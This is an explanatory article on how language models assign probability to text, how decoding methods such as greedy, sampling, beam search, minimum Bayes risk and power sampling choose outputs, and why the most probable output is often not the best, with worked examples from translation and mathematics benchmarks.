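# When a language model's most probable outputs are not its best: likelihood, evaluation and latent capability

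## How a language model assigns probability to text, and how its outputs are judged

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some text to continue, called the prompt, it computes the probability of each possible next piece. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents build their outputs by choosing these pieces one after another. The probabilities don't measure how good the resulting text is, so its quality has to be judged some other way. For example, a model may be able to produce a correct answer but give it such a low probability that it almost never appears in a single run.

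One example is a research-level mathematics problem that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote for Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The answer is one large integer, and the official solution reaches it in seven steps. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, compiled with the AI coding tool Claude Code, describes eleven independent runs of one model under identical conditions. One run gave the correct integer. Two answered zero, three gave estimates between 6.4% and 6.8% too high, and five submitted code that did not yield the right value. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, identifies the model as GPT-5.4 in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and reports that no model had solved the problem before.

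Anyone who saw only one of these runs would probably have concluded that the model could not solve the problem. One success in eleven runs shows that it could, but gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 41%. The wording of the successful run gave no reason to trust it over the others, since it presented the result as "our best guess" and the wrong runs were also full of doubt.

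### Tokens and the probability of a whole text

Language models work with tokens, such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

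*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action a customer-support agent might take next. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The system chooses a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position.

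The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. If the output *y* consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ and the prompt is *x*, then its sequence probability is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and the output is "It is 56". The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "is" a probability of 0.9 once "It" is in place, and "56" a probability of 0.8 after "It is". The sequence probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. (Strictly, a marker that ends the text contributes a fourth factor, taken here as 1.)

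Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number that is at most one, so long texts have tiny probabilities even when each token is likely. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000.

### From probabilities to one output

A model's probabilities do not by themselves determine what it outputs. That takes a rule for choosing tokens, known as a decoding method.

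Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the customer-support case, it always looks up the order. The rule involves no randomness, so in principle a given prompt always produces the same output. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that on shared servers, the way the system batches requests can slightly shift the computed probabilities, which may change the token chosen when two are nearly tied.

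Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same agent looks up the order about 64% of the time and escalates about 20% of the time. A different token can change the agent's actions as well as its wording. It can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information and affects the rest of the run.

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every raw score by the temperature *T* and then applies the softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out, as the figures from Hydari and Iqbal show:

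| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A temperature of exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software that allows this setting usually switches to greedy decoding.

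Truncation removes the unlikely tokens. Top-*k* truncation keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *k* = 2, the agent looks up the order 76% of the time and escalates 24% of the time. Top-*p* truncation keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9, it keeps three of the four actions and drops the denial. It keeps fewer tokens at steps where the model's probabilities are concentrated and more where they are spread more evenly.

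The case for truncation is that small risks add up over a long text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token text sampled without truncation is then almost certain to contain at least one of them, and the model has to continue from that mistake.

Users do not always control these settings, because several frontier models now reject any sampling settings other than their defaults. Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0, while DeepSeek documents a temperature of 0.6 with *p* = 0.95.

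### Three meanings of "most likely"

The phrase "the model's most likely answer" can mean three things. The greedy output is what greedy decoding returns. The mode is the single most probable complete output, as defined in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022). The modal answer is the final answer with the largest total probability over all the ways of reaching it.

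All of them can differ even in a small tree. Suppose a model answers a counting question in two tokens. The first is "Answer:" with probability 0.6 or "Total:" with probability 0.4. After "Answer:" the next token is "12" (0.4), "18" (0.3) or "eighteen" (0.3). After "Total:" it is "15" (0.7) or "18" (0.3).

| Complete output | Sequence probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: 12 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 12 |
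| Answer: 18 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 18 |
| Answer: eighteen | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 18 |
| Total: 15 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 15 |
| Total: 18 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 18 |

Greedy decoding picks "Answer:" and then "12", an output with probability 0.24. It misses the mode, "Total: 15", which has probability 0.28, because it commits to "Answer:" before considering how probable "15" is after "Total:". The modal answer is 18, whose three wordings have a combined probability of 0.48, though none exceeds 0.18 on its own. The table gives no evidence about which answer is correct.

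The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example in which greedy decoding fails to find the most probable sequence. The greedy path has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, and another path has a higher one. When a model writes out its reasoning, the connection between the most probable answer and any single output can be even weaker, because a great many different chains of reasoning may end in the same number while each has a negligible probability.

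The greedy output takes one run to find. The mode is much harder to find because there are too many candidates to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Beam search approximates the mode by keeping several of the most probable partial outputs at each step, whereas greedy decoding keeps only one. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, note that sampling many outputs and keeping the most probable one (a form of best-of-N) also reaches the mode as the number of samples grows without bound. The usual way to estimate the modal answer is self-consistency, which means sampling repeatedly and choosing the most common final answer.

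Lowering the temperature does not always move a model towards its mode, because temperature acts on one token at a time. In the tree above, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of the mode, "Total: 15", from 28% to 26% and raises that of "Answer: 12" from 24% to about 33%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete outputs and rescaling them would have kept "Total: 15" as the most probable output. Zenn and Geiping show that, except in special cases, no single token-level temperature reproduces this kind of sharpening over whole sequences.

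### Which outputs a model can produce in practice

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. For an ordinary language model, this set is no guide to ability. The softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, because exponentials are always positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too. In that sense, any language model "can" produce a correct proof of any provable theorem, but it can also produce every false proof of the same length.

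Any temperature above zero leaves the formal support unchanged, but truncation shrinks it. In the tree above, top-*p* truncation with *p* = 0.5 keeps only "Answer:" at the first step, which makes the most probable output, "Total: 15", impossible.

A more useful notion is effective support, meaning the outputs probable enough to appear within a stated number of samples under stated decoding settings. Wu and colleagues apply a version of it to whole questions, counting a question as within a model's "empirical support" if at least one of *n* samples passes an automatic check. If each sample succeeds independently with probability *s*, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. When *s* is 0.1%, ten samples give a 1% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give 63%. Testers who draw ten samples and testers who draw ten thousand can therefore reach different conclusions about what the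 model can do, each correct for the number of samples drawn.

One can also choose a chance of success and calculate how much work is needed to reach it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls the least such work a "reliable work budget". If work is measured in independent samples, an answer with a 0.1% chance per sample needs 2,995 samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The paper also distinguishes whether an answer can be obtained from whether it is likely. If an interface lets users dictate token choices, they may be able to obtain an answer that random sampling would almost never produce.

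Some papers use similar terms to mean something else. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), "effective support size" is the exponential of the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. It measures how spread out one distribution is and doesn't involve a sampling budget. For the customer-support case at temperature 1, it is about 2.6.

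### What evaluators check and how they err

A sequence's probability does not measure its quality. The basic training objective rewards a model for predicting its training text and, as Aboulalaâ stresses, has no term for whether a statement is true. Judging quality takes an evaluator, which can be a person, a reference answer or another program. A verifier is an evaluator that accepts, rejects or scores candidate outputs so that a system can choose among them.

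Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, start from an ideal function that scores how acceptable an output is to the user. This function is rarely available, so in practice a reward replaces it, and often a learned score replaces the reward. Both substitutions can introduce errors, in which bad outputs are accepted or good ones are rejected. The common evaluators differ in where those errors come from.

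| Evaluator | What it checks | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | The whole output, including its reasoning | Slow and costly; can miss a subtle flaw |
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches a reference | Accepts a lucky answer with bad reasoning; the key itself may be wrong |
| Test suite | Whether code gives the right results on chosen inputs | Accepts code that fails on inputs nobody tested |
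| Proof checker | Whether each formal step follows from the rules | The formal statement may not say what its author meant |
| Reward model | How well the output matches learned preferences | Favours features that went along with quality in its training data |
| Language model as judge | Whatever its instructions ask for | May share the blind spots of the model under test |

Even carefully built answer keys need correcting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 revision of the benchmark corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one of them in the automatic grader. Because of these faults, correct answers had been rejected. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two versions of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both problems,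 and three other models or settings for one.

False acceptances distort results more when there are many samples. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for their own measurements, which use thousands of samples per question. Suppose a model never truly solves a question, but the check wrongly passes one output in a thousand. After 4,096 samples, the question has a 98% chance of being counted as solved. An error rate that would hardly matter when testing one output per question can therefore produce what looks like a rare success.

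When there is no short reference answer to compare an output against, people usually have to judge it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review for a set of research-level proof problems. When one of the company's models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances between points in the plane, outside mathematicians checked the proof (OpenAI, 2026). Expert reviewers can check an entire argument, but hardly anyone could have thousands of samples reviewed this way.

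### A correct answer at 15%

In an invented example, a question has one correct answer and the answer key has no mistakes. Under fixed decoding settings, the model's sampled outputs end in the correct answer with probability 15% and in one particular wrong answer with probability 40%. The other 45% is spread over more than 45 other wrong answers, each with a probability below 1%. An answer's probability is the total probability of all outputs that end in it, whatever reasoning comes before it.

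The modal answer is therefore the wrong one, which has a probability of 40%. Suppose greedy decoding also returns this answer, which we have to assume separately because the greedy output need not end in the modal answer, as in the tree with 12 and 18. The model will then fail this question every time it is tested with one greedy output. If the test instead draws one sample, the model will be correct 15% of the time. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct, called pass@k, rises as k increases.

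## Why the most probable text is often not the best

The question with a correct answer at 15% was invented, but machine translation supplied the first well-measured real cases in which the most probable output was not the best, mostly between 2017 and 2022. Translation systems at the time used beam search to approximate the mode, the most probable translation. Wider beams, which keep more candidates, tend to find more probable translations, but quality fell as beams grew wide. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, call this the "beam search curse" and trace it to a 2017 paper by Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles.

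### The empty translation

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the mode, the model's most probable translation. The search uses the probability of beam search's translation as its starting threshold. It then extends partial translations one token at a time and drops any whose probability falls below the threshold, since adding tokens can never raise a sequence's probability. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's probability. The most probable translation found by the end is guaranteed to be the mode.

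They ran this search on the 2,169 sentences of the WMT15 English-German test set. For 51.8% of them, the mode was the empty translation, which contains only the end-of-text marker. The table uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human reference translation.

| Search method | BLEU | Outputs that are not the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
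| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search had hidden the problem because it never compares partial translations of different lengths. Suppose the end marker has a probability of 0.01% as the first token. If at least ten ordinary words are more likely to come first, a beam of width 10 discards the empty translation at the first step. The search can then return a good 25-token translation whose tokens average 65% each, even though its total probability is about 0.002%, a fifth of the empty translation's.

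Even beam search with a width of 100 failed to find the mode, the model's most probable output, for 53.6% of sentences. Ordinary decoding therefore depended on this failure for its respectable scores. With the original model, the mode was empty for nearly every sentence longer than 40 tokens. A larger and better model still had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences.

### The likelihood trap

Very probable text can be bad even when it isn't empty. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations written by the language model GPT-2. The continuations were all 30 tokens long and covered a wide range of probabilities. Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. If the logarithms are natural, −58 corresponds to an average probability of about 14% per token.

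In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was about the Atlanta Falcons football team. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 was readable sports news, but one with −14, or about 63% per token, soon began repeating the prompt word for word. A continuation of a different prompt, at −229, was gibberish. Zhang and colleagues called the fall in quality at the highest likelihoods the "likelihood trap". Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples were more probable than the point where quality began to fall, so ordinary sampling rarely leads to the trap, while searching for the most probable text leads directly to it.

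### Testing the explanations

Length can explain the empty translations, since long texts have such low probabilities, but it can't explain the repetition. Stahlberg and Byrne tested the effect of length by restricting their exact search. When they required a translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many outputs were still far too short. When they fixed the length to that of the human reference, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search on the 48% of sentences they could process, so the most probable translation of the right length was good. But Zhang's continuations were all the same length, and quality still collapsed.

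A deeper explanation is that probability is split among many good wordings. A sentence may have thousands of acceptable translations, each with a tiny share of the probability, but only one empty translation. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. Between English and German, the distinct translations in each set of samples covered on average only 7% to 9% of the total probability. Across six translation directions, the empty translation appeared in the samples for 3% to 33% of test sentences, and when it did, it appeared 1.2 times on average. An output that rare can still be the most probable one if no single good translation is more probable.

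This explanation predicts that bad modes should be common where many outputs are acceptable and rare where few are. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* found that bad modes and the beam search curse affected translation but not grammatical error correction, where a faulty sentence usually has few plausible corrections. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) found that as source sentences got longer, the empty translation became less probable but was the mode more often, because the probability of each individual good translation fell faster.

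Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent this. It raises the probability of the training texts, but it does not require the mode to be a good summary of the distribution, as Müller and Sennrich (2021) point out in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. In the 25-token example above, cutting the end marker's probability from 0.01% to 0.001% would put the good translation ahead. But this would lower the training loss (the negative log-probability of the reference translation) by only about 0.00009, from a total of about 10.8, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to make the correction.

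Changing the training objective can reduce the mismatch between probability and quality. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) trained translation language models so that the log-probabilities of different translations correlated with their quality scores. Before this training, beam search of width 5 did worse than drawing ten samples and keeping the one that a learned quality metric ranked highest. Afterwards, beam search matched the best of 100 samples. However, a beam of width 5 is far from an exact search, so the most probable translation may still have been bad.

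Noise in the training data can make a model's most probable output a bad one, even when the model learns its data perfectly. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a sentence with 20 equally good translations and a data set where noise replaces a fraction ε of the examples with one of 10 bad outputs. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the most probable output is good as long as ε is below one third. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, the limit is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, the most probable output would be bad, yet a person drawing samples would almost never see a bad one.

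Müller and Sennrich showed this effect in real systems by replacing some training translations with copies of the source sentence. When around 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search returned copies about 50% of the time. Such noise therefore helps determine which bad output becomes the most probable, and less noise is needed when there are more acceptable wordings.

Some noise makes sampled text worse without affecting the most probable text. Suppose every word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling error. Nearly every sampled story would contain an error, but the most probable story would have none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than incorrectly.

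### Typical text and the biased coin

Information theory offers a more general account. The information in a text is its negative log-probability, so a more predictable text carries less of it. The entropy of a distribution is the average information of its samples. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes the "expected information hypothesis", which holds that text people find human-like carries an amount of information close to the entropy. The most probable text carries the least information, so its information can be well below the entropy.

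The most probable sequence can be very different from a typical one, as a biased coin shows. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence, and so the best single guess, is 100 heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads account for about 97%. The all-heads sequence carries 73.7 bits of information, while the entropy of the 100 tosses is 97.1 bits, and most sequences the coin produces carry within a few bits of that.

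Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on stories and news summaries by having people rate the original human texts and texts generated with several decoding methods. The human texts and the top-rated generated ones fell within one standard deviation of the model's entropy more often than random samples did. Texts inside that range had higher average ratings than texts outside it, and poorly rated texts tended to carry too little information. The pattern held after correcting for length.

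However, a text can carry the right amount of information and still be bad. Random samples carry about the right amount on average, but in Eikema and Aziz's English-to-German tests a single sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, while beam search scored 34.9. The hypothesis describes how much information good text tends to carry, but it gives no way to tell good text from bad text that carries the same amount. The mathematics of typical sequences also assumes processes with stable long-run statistics. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not meet this condition, so the coin is only an analogy.

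### A task where the mode is usually right

Morphological inflection means producing a particular form of a word, such as the German genitive plural *Brüder* from *Bruder* ("brother"). There is nearly always only one correct form. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, ran exact search on models for 90 languages. With a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the empty string was never the most probable output, and exact search did not reduce accuracy (90.37%, compared with 90.34% for greedy decoding).

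These results show that neural models that generate text step by step do not always have bad most probable outputs. They also limit the claim in this section's title to tasks that allow many good outputs or to models that have learned their task poorly. Forster and colleagues could not tell how much each condition matters, because a shortage of training data also had an effect. For an older type of model, the most probable output was empty for 2% of inputs overall, but for 81% of those in Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples. The results on grammatical error correction suggest that ambiguity is the main cause in translation, but they do not rule out a shortage of data.

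### Choosing the output closest to the others

If good content is split over many wordings, a decoding method can look for what the wordings have in common. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this with a utility function *u*(*h*, *y*), which measures how good the candidate *h* would be if *y* were the correct output. It chooses the candidate with the highest average utility over the model's own distribution:

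$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, u(h, y).$$

The software can't compare all possible outputs, so it draws *n* samples, compares each one with all the others, and returns the one with the highest average utility.

In an invented example, a model has four possible translations of a sentence. The utility of two translations is twice the number of words they share, divided by their combined word count. Two identical translations score 1, even if both are empty.

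| Translation | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| the cat sleeps | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| the cat is sleeping | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| a cat is sleeping | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The translation "the cat is sleeping" shares two words with "the cat sleeps", for a utility of 4/7, and three with "a cat is sleeping", for a utility of 6/8. Its expected utility is 0.23 × 1 + 0.27 × 4/7 + 0.20 × 6/8 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.53, the highest of the four, although it is only the third most probable output. The empty translation is the most probable but shares no words with the others.

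The result depends on the utility function *u*. If *u* is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the method returns the most probable text. If *u* is instead 1 whenever two outputs have the same final answer, it returns the most probable final answer, so majority voting is a special case of the method.

With 30 samples per sentence, Eikema and Aziz found that the method scored higher than beam search for language pairs with little training data (26.0 against 24.3 METEOR) and lower between English and German (34.4 against 37.1). They used METEOR both to choose the translations and to score them, which favours their method. Müller and Sennrich also found no general advantage over beam search, and they found that the method inherited the biases of its utility function. With BLEU as the utility function, for instance, its translations were too short. But the method was much more robust to noise.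 In the experiment with copied sentences, it cut the share of copies from about 50% to below 10%, because a copy resembles few of the other samples.

### Do the failures persist in current models?

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and responses, makes empty modes rarer. In 2023, Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base model LLaMA-7B, but for only 16% and 7.7% with two instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models had other bad modes, such as a piece of the prompt. These models have 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models. The more recent studies below use greedy decoding or beam search rather than exact search.

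Decoding for high probability can still make models repeat themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to open-weight reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning. They counted an output as looping if the same stretch of 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its outputs, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Another 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%, and several ordinary instruction-tuned models barely looped, so the problem varies with training as well as size.

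One of the causes they propose resembles the split over many wordings, but occurs at single steps. Suppose that in the training data, the right next step of an argument follows 70% of the time and a restatement of an earlier fact follows 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones divides the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, which still has 30%, and may pick it again at the next similar point. Raising the temperature reduces the looping, but the smaller models' outputs remain longer than those of the larger model they learned from. The causes of repetition in general are still unknown. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes one family of explanations based on repetition in the training text and another based on mechanisms inside the trained network,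 with no broad comparison of independently trained models to decide between them.

Beam search has largely disappeared from chat and creative writing systems but remains common in translation, according to Aboulalaâ. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, found that the best beam width varies widely with the target language. They tried no width above 7 because earlier work had found very wide beams ineffective. On reasoning questions, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, found that beam search did not help three 7-billion-parameter models at any width when it ranked candidates by perplexity, a measure based on average token probability. They argue that choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance, and that this problem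 grows with the number of candidates.

One condition behind these failures is that probability is spread thinly over many outputs. Instruction tuning can remove this condition for short answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured how models distribute probability when choosing a number from 30 options. In one pair of models, the base model's most probable number was 17, at 17.8%, while the instruction-tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3%, so nearly every sample from it would be 15. No number was the correct choice in this task, so this concentration is not evidence that a model's most probable answer is right.

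## How well probability predicts correctness in reasoning models

In translation, the most probable output is often bad because many good wordings split the probability between them. A mathematics question usually has only one correct final answer, so probability could be a better guide there. Several methods for improving a model's answers without further training depend on probability being a useful guide. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states the premise that, among continuations of the same prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often.

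### Comparing probability with correctness at four levels

In June 2026, Zenn and Geiping tested when probability predicts correctness. They used 14 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with up to about 8 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were post-trained versions of them. The six benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (academic subjects), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (short Python programs) and IFEval (following explicit instructions, such as formatting rules).

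They capped outputs at 3,072 tokens and switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, in which the models often reached that limit before giving an answer. The results may therefore not carry over to frontier models that reason at much greater length.

Four of the eight decoding methods change the next-token probabilities at each step: low temperature, top-*k*, top-*p* and ε-sampling, which removes every token below a fixed probability. Beam search and best-of-N, which here keeps the most probable of N samples, search for the most probable complete output. The remaining two, Scalable Power Sampling and Power-SMC, shift probability towards complete outputs that are already likely under the model.

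| What differs | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The question | All question-answer pairs in one benchmark, with the same model and method | More probable answers were usually correct more often |
| The setting of one method | For example, best-of-8 against best-of-32 | Outputs nearly always became more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose |
| The decoding method | Each method at its best setting against a temperature of 0.25 | No method was reliably more accurate |
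| The sampled answer | 32 answers to the same prompt | Correlations centred on zero, except on MATH500 |

To compare answers across questions, Zenn and Geiping sorted them by log-probability into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500, weaker but positive on four other benchmarks, and negative on IFEval. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations, including on IFEval. Rank correlations showed the same pattern but were less extreme. Averaging within groups removes most of the scatter, so a near-perfect correlation does not mean that log-probability reliably predicts whether an individual answer is correct.

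Differences in question difficulty probably explain much of this correlation. In an invented example, ten answers to an easy question have log-probabilities between −20 and −30, and nine are correct. Ten answers to a hard question have log-probabilities between −80 and −90, and two are correct. Across all 20 answers, probability predicts correctness well. But if the mistakes fall at random within each set of ten, probability does not help in choosing among the answers to either question.

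Hard questions also tend to need longer solutions, which are less probable. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the rank correlations across questions barely changed when Zenn and Geiping used the average log-probability per token.

When answers to the same prompt differ in probability, the difficulty of the prompt cannot be the reason. The differences come partly from wording and detail, which need not affect the final answer. A correct solution with unusual phrasing can be thousands of times less probable than one in textbook style. A wrong solution may lose very little probability if it makes one plausible mistake and follows it with routine algebra.

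Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between probability and correctness separately for each prompt. These correlations were spread widely and roughly evenly around zero. They tended to be more positive on prompts where more of the 32 answers were correct, although the spread was large. Across benchmarks and models, higher accuracy also went with a stronger correlation across questions (*r* = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones).

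Probability is of limited help in choosing an answer. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting votes among sampled answers by their probability usually gave worse results than counting every vote equally. They also trained base models on the models' own high-probability outputs, which often helped on MATH500 but had mixed effects elsewhere.

### The power distribution

The most direct way to favour probable outputs is to raise every output's probability to a power α and rescale the results to add up to one:

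$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

This is the power distribution. It equals the model's own distribution at α = 1 and concentrates on the mode as α grows. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed sampling from it to improve the reasoning of base models.

A temperature of 1/α applies the same exponent to one token at a time. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the exact difference. Under the power distribution, the probability of choosing a token *v* next is proportional to

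$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha \times \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, y_{<t}, v)^\alpha,$$

where *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far and *c* runs over all possible continuations after *v*. Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. The second is large when a few continuations hold most of the probability and small when many continuations share it, so it takes account of what each token leads to.

In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model works out 2 + 2. It starts with a plan 40% of the time and guesses 60% of the time. It answers 4 with probability 95% after a plan and 55% after a guess. The columns on the right use a temperature of 0.25 and α = 4.

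| Output | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, then 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess, then 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, then 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| **Total correct** | **71%** | **74%** | **86%** |

Low temperature makes the model guess more often because guessing is the more probable first step. The power distribution favours planning because the single most probable output starts with a plan, and it raises accuracy here because that output is also correct.

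Nobody can compute the sum over all possible outputs, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. Their program writes text in blocks of 192 tokens. It drafts a block at a temperature of 0.25 and then attempts ten revisions. For each one it picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It replaces the old text *y* with the new text *y*′ with probability

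$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$

where *q*(*y*′ | *y*) is the probability of proposing *y*′ when the current text is *y*. The *q* terms correct for the fact that some texts come up as proposals more often than others. With unlimited revisions, the results would follow the power distribution exactly. With ten per block, the method generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

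### When sharpening raises accuracy

Let *f* be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, so that its average is the model's accuracy on a given prompt. As α increases, an output gains probability if its log-probability is above the current average and loses probability if it is below:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, p_\alpha(y) = p_\alpha(y)\left(\log p(y) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[\log p]\right).$$

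Multiplying by *f* and adding up over all outputs gives an identity that Zenn and Geiping state in their paper:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}(f, \log p).$$

For a given prompt, the covariance on the right is positive when correct outputs have a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones. It equals *A*(1 − *A*) times the difference between those averages, where *A* is the accuracy on that prompt. Sharpening only moves probability between outputs for the same question, so it cannot use the strong correlation across questions.

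Suppose a model gives three possible outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 4, the fourth powers of these probabilities are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, which rescale to 86.6%, 11.2% and 2.2%. Accuracy rises from 50% to about 87% if only the first output is correct, and falls from 50% to about 13% if only the first is wrong.

The covariance can also change sign as α grows. Suppose one wrong output has a probability of 30%, the only correct one has 28%, and 42 other wrong outputs have 1% each. Accuracy rises from 28% to 45% at α = 2, because sharpening makes the 42 improbable outputs much less likely. It then falls to 43% at α = 4 and 25% at α = 16, as the most probable output, which is wrong, gains probability. This is one reason a moderate exponent can work best. Karan and Du got their best results on MATH500 with α = 4, and Ji and colleagues found that α = 8 did worse than 4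 or 5.

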